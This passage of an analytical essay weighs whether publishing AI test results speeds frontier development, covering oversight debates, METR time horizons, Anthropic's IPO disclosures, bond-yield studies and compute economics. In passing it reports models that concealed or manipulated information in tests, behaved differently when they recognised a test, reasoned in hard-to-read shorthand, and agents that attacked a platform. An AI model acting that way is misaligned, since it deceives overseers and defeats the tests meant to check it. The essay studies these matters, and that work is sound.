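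Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay like this. He pointed out that Auto-GPT did not work, and that breaking a task into pieces rarely improved a model's results. He expected developers to turn to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and to apply it to whole tasks. A model trained this way can use any method that earns the reward, including one that people cannot follow. Habryka thought this was one of the worst ways to build AI if people want to oversee it, but he still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

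Christiano replied that models already did much better when they wrote out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, and he offered to bet that this advantage would grow. He added that he favoured a better understanding of agents that work in readable steps, and was not recommending end-to-end training. Another reader pointed Habryka to Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft* and depends on its scaffolding. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get further with training.

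Agents reason at length in words, as Christiano expected. Rein told AXRP that on longer tasks they take roughly 10 to 50 actions and reason before each one, and that some scaffolding has the model propose several actions, review them and choose the best. But developers now use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning, as Habryka expected. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 to the growth of this kind of training.

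The effect on oversight is worrying. In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes described about ten published samples of reasoning from OpenAI's model o1, which contained odd shorthand, half-sentences and contradictions. She could still roughly follow the reasoning, but expected further training to make this harder. Researchers were also looking for ways to let models reason in lists of numbers, which would be more efficient than words but unreadable.

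Readable agents were therefore a weaker reason for optimism by 2026 than in 2023, but the case for publishing test results does not depend on them. A reader who was less sure about agents thought the value of understanding capabilities was enough by itself to justify sharing a lot, and Christiano agreed.

### What would have happened anyway

Another of Christiano's readers thought the main issue was whether other people would soon do the same thing as the test anyway. The reader's example was ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. If someone is bound to try this, careful testers should try it first, in a controlled setting and before the model's release. But testers who build a more capable version than anyone else would have, or build it much sooner, may create a new danger.

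Testers cannot always know which of these they are doing. Christiano's examples of simultaneous invention suggest that most ideas would soon have appeared anyway, and ARC Evals believed this about Auto-GPT. But any developer can use the same excuse. If each builds a dangerous system because it expects its rivals to, the system gets built even though none would have built it otherwise.

Published scores can add to that pressure. One reader worried that developers would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without saying which model achieved it. The team had already made comparisons harder by publishing the number of agents that completed each task. METR's time-horizon chart does name the models. METR chose not to colour them by company or publish a leaderboard, but developers have competed over the scores anyway.

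Secrecy can also make a race more dangerous. In one mathematical model of an AI race, the effect of secrecy depended on how far extra investment in capability decided the winner. When luck still mattered a good deal, the race was most dangerous if companies could not see each other's progress. Public information was most dangerous only when investment largely decided the winner.

### Which premises have held up

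The premise that insiders already know what models can do is better supported for researchers than for investors. One METR researcher has defended the time-horizon chart on similar grounds, arguing that companies already believed AI might soon be able to improve itself and were working towards it, so the chart mainly informed the public. If the chart's main effect had been to speed up that work, the researcher would expect companies to ask METR how to improve their agents, customers to choose models by their time horizons, and developers to set time-horizon targets in their plans.

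These would be good signs of an effect on developers, but a pension fund could buy more AI bonds because of the chart without producing any of these signs. Many of the people who now finance AI are outsiders who have never worked with a frontier model. Christiano argued that published results inform outsiders most, which makes publishing more helpful when the outsider is a senator and more harmful when the outsider is a bond buyer. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* takes nearly the opposite view of how much the public learns.

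Even insiders know less than Christiano supposed. Rein said that METR's own staff disagree about how good current systems are. He also became less certain about the practical value of AI after METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down without their noticing. These programmers worked on open-source software, not at frontier companies, but they misjudged tools they were using themselves. If insiders also learn from tests, the tests can do more to improve their precautions, but also more to speed up their work.

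The claim that governments respond to evidence more than investors do looks weaker than it did in 2023. Since then, investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars, while the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Neither fact shows how investors or governments responded to test results in particular, and some tests have changed what developers and governments did. Policy groups have also used the results. The Center for AI Policy cited METR's chart when it called for stronger safeguards.

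In September 2026 METR sent the US Senate written testimony about a real incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This fits Christiano's caveat that a serious accident could influence governments more than a test. It also means that METR had built up the expertise senators wanted before the incident happened.

Christiano's remark about diminishing returns concerned how much each extra dollar speeds up progress. Shortages of chips and electricity still limit that, although investors turned out to have far more money to give than his remark might suggest. A bigger problem for his argument is that progress no longer depends so heavily on scale. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, computing power and time horizons both used to grow three- to fourfold a year, but time horizons then began to grow about tenfold a year. The post attributes the faster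 growth to reinforcement learning, which improved models a great deal while using only a fraction of the total training compute.

If a new training method can matter this much, information that points researchers towards it can speed up AI without attracting any new money. Test tasks may be especially useful to researchers because reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can score, and many of METR's tasks are built that way. METR keeps many of its tasks private, which reduces this danger. Disclosing a company's internal measurements could reveal more. Some critics of broad transparency rules expect such measurements to show rivals which research is working and help them raise money to copy it.

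The timing argument has weakened the most since Christiano made it. Agents are now among the industry's main products, so developers have probably already made many of the easy improvements he had in mind. Much of the new money goes into chips and data centres, where he thought a speed-up now leads to more speed later. It is also unclear whether a later day is still worth twice as much as a day now, since AI systems are already powerful and governments are already paying attention. If each day of speed-up now leads to only 0.2 days of slowdown later, and a later day is worth 1.5 times a day now, the net loss is 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 days.

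The case for publication in 2026 therefore depends on large benefits, because the extra speed can no longer be assumed harmless. Christiano expected the benefits to fade as dangerous capabilities became obvious, but they have only partly faded, since even METR's staff were still underestimating the models in early 2026.

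## How investors have responded to safety findings

Critics of testing, advocates of assurance and Paul Christiano all expect safety information to bring at least some extra money into frontier AI. Others think that warnings drive investors away, or that investors hardly notice them. Publishing an alarming result would slow development if warnings deter investors, and would barely change its pace if investors ignore them.

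### Warnings that frighten investors away

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in a podcast interview, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (2026), that respected people had done a lot of damage by talking about the end of the world. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him as saying that when 90% of the message is doom, "we're scaring people from making investments in AI that make it safer".

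The argument makes most sense if safety means, as it does for Huang, that a product works as advertised. A car is safe first of all because its brakes work. He told No Priors that the industry had greatly improved its models' reasoning and connected them to search, so that their output contained fewer made-up facts. Investors paid for that work. If warnings had scared investors off, today's models would be less reliable, and more of their mistakes would reach patients, drivers and customers.

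Huang also worries about a slower effect, through government. He fears that when academics and chief executives describe catastrophes to officials who don't know the technology well, the resulting rules will suffocate start-ups. One host asked whether the people giving these warnings wanted regulation that would shut out competitors. Huang said he didn't know, and conceded that pessimists say many sensible things.

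He named no investor who had backed out, and Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips. The four largest cloud companies went on to plan more than $700 billion of capital spending for the year. They might have spent even more without the warnings, so this does not refute him, but any investors who were scared off were too few to stop the boom.

The same warning can also attract investment. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* responds to Huang by arguing that AI companies use society-wide risks as marketing, because a dangerous product seems full of potential. Huang was also complaining about predictions of doom rather than safety tests, which can have good results.

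### Why investors might ignore a catastrophe

An investor can believe that AI may kill everyone and still have no financial reason to sell her AI shares. Suppose she puts the chance at 10% over the next ten years. Her AI shares will be worth $200 and her government bonds $120 if humanity survives, and both will be worthless to her if it doesn't. The risk lowers the expected value of the shares to $180 and of the bonds to $108, so the shares are still worth two thirds more than the bonds.

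An investor cannot insure against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the claim. If she sells her shares in protest, another investor buys them and the company carries on. Even a frightened investor may therefore decide based only on revenue.

Investors who ignore the risk of extinction still have reason to worry about smaller disasters that a company would survive, because limited liability does little to protect shareholders of a very valuable company from those losses. If a company worth $1 trillion has to pay $100 billion in damages, its shareholders bear the whole loss. According to CBS News, Anthropic has warned investors that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, and that the entire insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

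Investors also have reason to care about any fault that reduces sales. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said the more immediate question about misbehaving models was whether the companies could scale. A test of how often an agent exceeds its instructions could move a share price even if a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons did not.

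### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share offering tested these views on a huge scale. The company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that by late September news organisations had seen a draft in which 80 of 261 pages concerned risk. Anthropic filed the public version on Monday 26 October, the same day RTTNews published *Anthropic Announces SEC Filing For Proposed IPO* (2026).

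Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told them that in tests its models had tried to conceal or manipulate information. It also warned that the models it uses to help develop new ones could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or repair.

According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also disclosed that some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. This makes every reassuring result less informative. Suppose an investor thinks a model has an 80% chance of being sound, and a test detects 80% of unsound models while passing all sound ones. A pass raises her estimate to about 95%. If unsound models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test detects only 40% of them, and a pass raises her estimate to about 87%.

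Other warnings concerned the financial cost of caution. Anthropic said it had limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and might have given up revenue by doing so. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and can turn down a profitable deal on safety grounds. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

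Professionals disagreed about how seriously to take Anthropic's warnings. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which had already invested in Anthropic, stood to gain from a successful offering, and he played the warnings down when the draft leaked. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, reports that he said on television that people were "just reacting to a draft" and praised Anthropic for its unusual disclosures.

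### The largest offering on record

On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors had ordered about six times that many by the fourth day of the company's presentations to them, NDTV Profit reported. Anthropic and its founders then sold about 980 million shares at $83, according to The Tech Portal, raising $81.3 billion, 26% more than the original plan's maximum. Nearly all of the money went to the company. The founders sold 23.6 million of the shares, worth about $2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

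Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17, 17% above it (Mint, *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*). The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because investors were worried about the outlook for AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The offering shows that a frontier AI company can warn frankly about its risks and still raise money. It doesn't show whether the warnings lowered the price, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. The increase from $78 to $83 doesn't settle this either. Anthropic had published its prospectus two weeks before it set the price range, so the range should already have reflected any fear the warnings caused.

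A share sale also obscures how many investors stay away. Anthropic sold about 7.5% of its shares, so it needed only the most enthusiastic buyers. Even if the warnings had scared off half the people who would otherwise have bid, the remaining orders would have covered the offering six times. Orders also overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their request often ask for more than they want.

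Another $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to companies that included Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft. These buyers know frontier AI well, but their investment may not reflect their view of its safety. They sell chips and computing power to Anthropic or other developers, and some of what they invest may come back to them as orders, so they could profit from the deal even if they shared the company's fears.

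### Why investors bought despite the warnings

Revenue is the simplest explanation. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*.

At that rate of growth, analysts disagree so widely about Anthropic's value that a discount for safety concerns would be hard to see. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, while Arete Research set a price target of $300. If a warning convinced investors that the company had an extra 10% chance of ruin, the shares should lose about 10% of their value, or $8 at the offer price, which is small compared with the $208 gap between the two figures.

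The scarcity of shares in frontier developers probably helped too. Before the listing, investors who wanted to own one through the stock market had to buy Google, SpaceX or another company with large businesses outside AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who hopes to sell shares himself, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. A fund manager who can buy either one risky frontier developer or none may accept warnings that would deter her if she had ten to choose from.

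Investors may also have learned little from the warnings, because companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves in court. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but they have a weaker case if the company disclosed it in the prospectus. If lawyers would include a warning of catastrophe whether they thought the chance was 1% or 20%, investors cannot infer the likelihood from the warning.

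State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that a warning counts for more in a prospectus because the company becomes legally liable for what it writes there. This argument is stronger for specific facts, such as what models did in a test, than for the general danger of extinction, because a court can check whether a company got those facts wrong.

Most of the warnings were already known. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he also said the risk from current models was low. By 10 September the subject was familiar enough that Semafor's *How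 do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a parody prospectus in which a "Calamity Calibration Committee" assesses the odds.

Investors who had followed the news in September learned little from the October filing. Share prices can't show whether the earlier warnings frightened investors, because Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on an exchange. The offering can show only what investors would pay after years of such warnings.

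The best evidence that safety findings deter investors is that Anthropic sold its shares for less than people had expected. In early October people were discussing a value of $2 trillion, but at $83 a share the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Safety fears may explain part of that 25% gap, but so could the weak market and the huge cost of data centres, and the early figure may have been only what people hoped for. On the first morning of trading, with the same warnings in print, investors briefly valued the company at $2 trillion.

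### The fall below $83

Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November, their fourth day of trading, and closed at $81.91 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). AI shares in general had risen strongly the day before because Nvidia had reinstated Huang as its chief executive, but Anthropic's had not.

Analysts offered many reasons for the fall in Anthropic's shares below their IPO price. Peter Andersen, who runs an investment firm, thought the offering had been overpriced, like most, and that the market was now finding the shares' true value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also lists rising interest rates, sales by insiders, a possible slowdown in data-centre building, and cheaper models that anyone can download. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold more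 than $280 million of shares to the underwriters. Mint mentions public scrutiny of AI safety after a series of hacking incidents, but only as background. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the cause was not immediately clear.

Other large offerings suggest that the fall in Anthropic's shares needs no special explanation. Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that SpaceX fell below its offer price after about a month, and Facebook did so on its second day of trading in 2012. Neither company had warned investors about human extinction at nearly the length Anthropic did.

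The price then recovered, reaching $125 in December after Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*. Funds that copy the index have to buy every company in it, whatever its safety record. Earlier that week Anthropic had published research on flaws in some new encryption standards, but the price still rose.

### OpenAI's search for money

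In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after what the *Los Angeles Times* called a poor showing in safety evaluations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September. The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

The timing of the round shows that OpenAI still expected to find buyers, but it is weak evidence of how they reacted. A round of that size takes weeks to prepare, so OpenAI probably began before the public knew about the model. Investors in private talks may also have heard about the test results before the public did. The $1.4 trillion figure was OpenAI's asking price, which may differ from what investors were willing to pay.

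The outcome in November is more informative. The reported valuation of $1.25 trillion was 47% higher than in March but 11% lower than the figure reported in September. The 11% drop and the smaller investment, which was $15 billion at most, could mean that safety findings deterred investors. But technology shares had fallen sharply by then, which would lower the price of any AI company, and more money may follow.

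Even if the failed tests caused the whole 11% drop in valuation, the effect would be modest. To raise $15 billion, a company has to sell about 1.07% of itself at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and 1.2% at $1.25 trillion. The founders and earlier investors end up owning slightly less of the company, but it can buy just as many chips.

Holding back a model because of safety findings can be good news for investors as well as bad. It shows that the model had a problem, but also that the company will act on its tests. It delays sales but may prevent an expensive accident. Investors who disagree about which of these effects matters most could trade with one another at an almost unchanged price, so a steady valuation doesn't prove that they ignored the decision.

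OpenAI's plan to list its shares has been more sensitive to safety concerns. The company filed a confidential draft in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead "amid mounting safety risks", as the Los Angeles Times put it. That phrase may describe only the timing of the decision, not the reason for it. OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan.

If OpenAI delayed its share listing for safety reasons, safety affected its funding without any investor refusing to invest. A company that lists its shares soon after a failed test must describe the failure in a prospectus and accept liability for the description, so its managers may prefer to fix the problem first. The delay slows development only if OpenAI cannot raise similar sums privately in the meantime, and it raised at least $11 billion in November.

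### How an event study works

Economists have a standard method for separating the effect of a piece of news from everything else that moves a price. In an event study, they estimate how a share would normally have moved on the day, given what the market did, and subtract that from how it actually moved:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

In this formula, b measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and a is the share's average daily return when the market's return is zero. Researchers estimate both from earlier months of trading, then check whether the abnormal return is larger than the share's ordinary daily swings. To estimate how a type of news affects share prices, they average abnormal returns over many similar events, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

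The method works well only if the news is a surprise, researchers know exactly when investors heard it, and nothing else important happened at the same time. AI safety news often meets none of these conditions. The public learned about the risks described in Anthropic's prospectus gradually, through resignations, a leaked draft and then the filing.

Until November 2026, a suitable share price was also hard to find. Researchers could use the price of a listed shareholder such as Amazon, which owns 14.7% of Anthropic, but any effect would be small. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the offer price. If bad safety news had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would have lost about $16 billion. That is 0.8% of Amazon's $2 trillion value, a change that an ordinary day's trading could easily hide.

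### A training delay on a good day for the shares

Once Anthropic was listed, its share price could show within hours how investors reacted to a safety decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to MarketBeat, the shares rose 7.6%, from $91.88 at the previous trading day's close to $98.85. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives a similar figure.

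MarketBeat attributes investors' optimism to revenue growth, a general recovery in AI shares and Anthropic's upcoming entry into a set of MSCI indexes, rather than to the delay, which it rates as neutral. The entry took effect at the close of trading that same day, so index funds had to buy shares. The research firm Intropic estimated that they could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer, Dina reports.

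If AI shares as a group rose 3% that day, and Anthropic's normally move one and a half times as much, with an a of zero, the expected gain is 4.5% and the abnormal return is 3.1%. Neither assumption about Anthropic's shares rests on data, because they had traded for only six days before the announcement. They had fallen 6.5% on one of those days and risen 12% over the next two, so a move of 3.1% would not be unusual.

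The episode makes a strongly negative reaction to the delay unlikely. If the delay had cut the company's value by 10%, other news would have had to raise it by about 20% on the same day to produce the actual gain. Either a small loss or a small gain from the delay would fit the facts.

Anthropic's training delay is also not a clean test of how investors respond to bad results. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision. In the same essay, he called for compulsory testing of commercial models and for blocking those whose safety lags behind their capabilities. Investors may have liked rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

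### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is an event study of American government bonds. Bond yields can reflect investors' views on AI because an investor who expects it to transform the economy, or to end the world, should change how much she saves, and this affects interest rates.

A textbook model of saving shows how. If r is the long-term interest rate after inflation, then

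r = d + γg − ½γ²σ² + h

where d is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, σ is the uncertainty about that growth, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

With an impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a γ of 1 and no uncertainty or risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 5%, the rate rises to 6%, because people who expect to be rich soon see less reason to save. If they instead expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the rate rises to 4%, because saving is pointless if nobody will be alive to spend the money. Uncertainty lowers the rate because nervous people save more. Fear of extinction would therefore affect bond yields even if investors kept their AI shares.

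Andrews and Farboodi first examined 15 release dates of major models from five developers, according to MIT Sloan. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), the two economists report that yields on 10- to 30-year bonds fell around those dates, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for weeks. Corporate bond yields also fell.

In the simple model, a fall means that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the fall. If a 0.1-point fall came entirely from reduced fear of extinction, investors would have lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade by about one percentage point. If it came entirely from growth, their forecast of consumption in 30 years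 would have been about 3% lower than before the release.

A larger version of the study makes the result harder to interpret. In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi reported on 30 release dates from four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, mostly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Under the simple model, this implies that investors who see faster AI progress expect slower consumption growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes, which is odd. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that both doom and abundance should push long-term rates up.

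Economists have not settled on why bond yields fall after AI releases. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a discussion on the blog thetwocents, Howard Kung and James Paron question whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth. One possibility is that the investors who set bond prices expect AI to enrich other people and threaten their own incomes. They would then buy safe bonds after an impressive release, and yields would fall even though these investors expected the economy as a whole to grow faster.

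Thirty dates is also a small sample. Long-term yields respond to inflation figures, central banks and wars, and over several weeks some of these effects will inevitably mix with the effect of a release. Andrews and Farboodi used statistical tests designed for small samples, and the falls remained significant. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the tests do not identify what investors were reacting to.

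Andrews and Farboodi studied model releases. On the day of a release, investors learn what the model can do, what it costs and, often, how it did in its safety tests. To isolate the effect of the safety news, a researcher would have to compare releases that were equally impressive but came with more or less alarming safety reports. The study did not make this comparison, so a fall in yields may have nothing to do with safety.

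If releases do lower long-term yields, they make borrowing for data centres slightly cheaper. The big cloud companies and Oracle had sold $370 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November. A yield 0.1 percentage points lower on that amount would save them about $370 million a year, or roughly 0.05% of the capital spending that the four largest planned for 2026.

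## How far extra capital speeds up the frontier

Cheaper borrowing or a larger share sale matters for safety only if the developer can use the money to make faster progress. Much of the money goes to other things, and some of the chips it will buy do not exist yet.

### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic (2026) said the $65 billion it raised in May 2026 would support safety research, more computing power to meet demand, and products and partnerships, but it did not say how much would go to each.

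The company's accounts show that it spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025, including $7.33 billion on compute, according to the Los Angeles Times. The compute figure covers both developing models and running them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, had earlier estimated the split from press reports: $4.1 billion (42%) for research and development compute, $2.7 billion (28%) for serving customers, and $2.9 billion (30%) for staff and everything else. Epoch's total is lower than the one in the prospectus, so its proportions are more useful than its amounts.

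Most research compute goes into experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of this paid for the final training of models it released. The rest paid for testing ideas, generating training data and building models that were never released. Final training's share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If Anthropic resembled OpenAI, about 4 cents of the average dollar it spent in 2025 went to the final training of released models and 38 cents to other research compute.

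An extra dollar from an investor probably buys more research than the average dollar. Customers already pay for the computing power that serves them. Epoch's figures imply that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion from services that cost $2.7 billion to run. Research brings in no money until a model is on sale, so it depends more on investors.

Developers could also spend extra capital on hiring, but researchers need chips to test their ideas, so hiring more people without buying more chips may gain them little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites only one attempt to measure how well staff can replace computing power, and it was inconclusive.

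### Why each improvement costs more

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The index rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

gain in points = 6.5 × ln(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

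Doubling computing power adds about 4.5 points, however much the developer started with. Each additional point therefore takes about 17% more computing power, which costs $170 million for a developer with a $1 billion training budget and $1.7 billion for one with a $10 billion budget.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same score with less computing power. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year. A threefold improvement adds about 7 points, the same as tripling the number of chips. Algorithmic improvements also have diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ones first and some have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

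Computing power and algorithms also depend on each other. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and some new methods work well only in very large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A developer short of chips would therefore make slower progress on algorithms.

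### The elasticity of pace

The elasticity of pace with respect to investment is the percentage change in the speed of progress for each 1% increase in investment. If 10% more investment makes progress 5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5.

The closest published estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that computing power is what limits research on algorithms, and note that time horizons and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under those conditions, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If a developer multiplied its computing power by 1.7 each year instead of tripling it, both growth rates would halve, and its time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

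Part of the model was checked on two families of openly available AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with computing power roughly as the model requires, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest AI models. The recent faster growth in time horizons fits less well, because growth in computing power did not speed up to match.

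The elasticity of 1 applies to the growth rate of computing power. A single funding round is more likely to raise the amount of computing power once, which has a smaller effect. Suppose a developer triples its computing power and improves its algorithms threefold every year, and so gains about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If it now has 10% more computing power than planned, and keeps that advantage, it gains an extra 0.6 points, or 16 days of progress. If the additional experiments also make its algorithms 10% better, the total gain is 32 days.

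A developer that gets 10% more computing power progresses about 4% to 9% faster in the year the extra chips arrive. If that computing power took 10% more money, the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to spending is between 0.4 and 0.9 for that year. Afterwards the developer stays a few weeks ahead of its old schedule but returns to its previous pace, unless it gets another increase.

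### Feedback from AI-assisted research

AI models now help researchers build the next models, which could make extra computing power more valuable. A better model raises researchers' productivity, they find better algorithms, and the next model improves further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in chips or staff. Their condition is

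return to research × extra research effort per point × points from better algorithms > 1

The first term is about 1, because algorithms have improved at roughly the same rate as research effort has grown. The last term is 6.5, from the formula for computing power. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

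Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. But they also think it has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

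A loop below the threshold still magnifies the effect of investment. At 9% per point, each improvement eventually leads to another about 56% as large, so the total comes to about 2.3 times the first improvement. The developer's 16-day gain from 10% more computing power would become about 36 days. If Claude has only doubled the engineers' productivity, the total is 1.4 times the first improvement, and the gain would be 22 days.

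Better models attract revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which creates a second loop. Cunningham and colleagues could not estimate how strong this loop is. They say investors' expectations finance most of developers' budgets, and they would like companies to publish data on how financing costs respond to new capabilities. Data on how financing costs respond to safety results would be even more useful for judging the acceleration effect.

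### What money cannot buy quickly

A developer can get more computing power within months by renting chips that already exist. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, and it expected to have all the capacity by December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But SpaceX could have used those chips for its own Grok models, so the deal speeds up the frontier only to the extent that Anthropic makes better use of them than SpaceX would have.

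Renting chips from companies outside the frontier adds more computing power. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers still use a minority of the world's AI computing power, so theirs can grow faster than the total supply if they take a larger share. Within a few years, that share may be so large that their computing power can grow only as fast as manufacturers produce chips.

Producing more AI chips takes time because they need a special kind of fast memory, which only a few companies make in large quantities, and a new memory factory takes years to build. If many developers raise more money while the supply is fixed, they mostly bid up the price. If they spend 10% more in a year when manufacturers can deliver only 4% more chips than planned, the price rises by nearly 6%, and an elasticity that would have been 0.5 falls to about 0.2.

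Data centres also need land, buildings and electricity. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. Money can solve part of the power problem, but it is less effective against local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

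Developers have also increased training compute by training each model for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, when training runs will reach about nine months and extending them further will no longer make economic sense. Developers will then need even more chips to keep up the same growth.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because developers would put more effort into algorithms.

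A developer's own safety pause also limits how far extra capital can speed up progress. Anthropic said in November that it would delay training its next model for at least six weeks. Extra money cannot bring that training forward during the delay, though the company can still spend it on experiments, customers or security. On the figures above, a developer would need almost 30% more computing power to gain six weeks of progress, so a short pause can outweigh the effect of a fairly large increase in funding.

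### Paying now for speed later

These limits are much weaker over several years, because suppliers build more when someone promises to buy. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity on Google-designed chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The leases it had signed but not yet started, mostly for compute and infrastructure, rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic must make many of its payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so a supplier can borrow against the contract.

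Anthropic's share sale is therefore unlikely to have much effect on its computing power in 2027. By November it had committed roughly $900 billion to purchases and leases, but only $70.7 billion of that was due by the end of September 2027, Observer reports. The cash it already held could have covered that amount almost twice. The new money gives suppliers more reason to believe its promises for 2028 and later.

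If good safety results helped sell those shares, the results may speed up development two or three years after investors read them. The speedup would come from new chips, and Christiano thought speedups of that kind were the least likely to bring a slowdown later.

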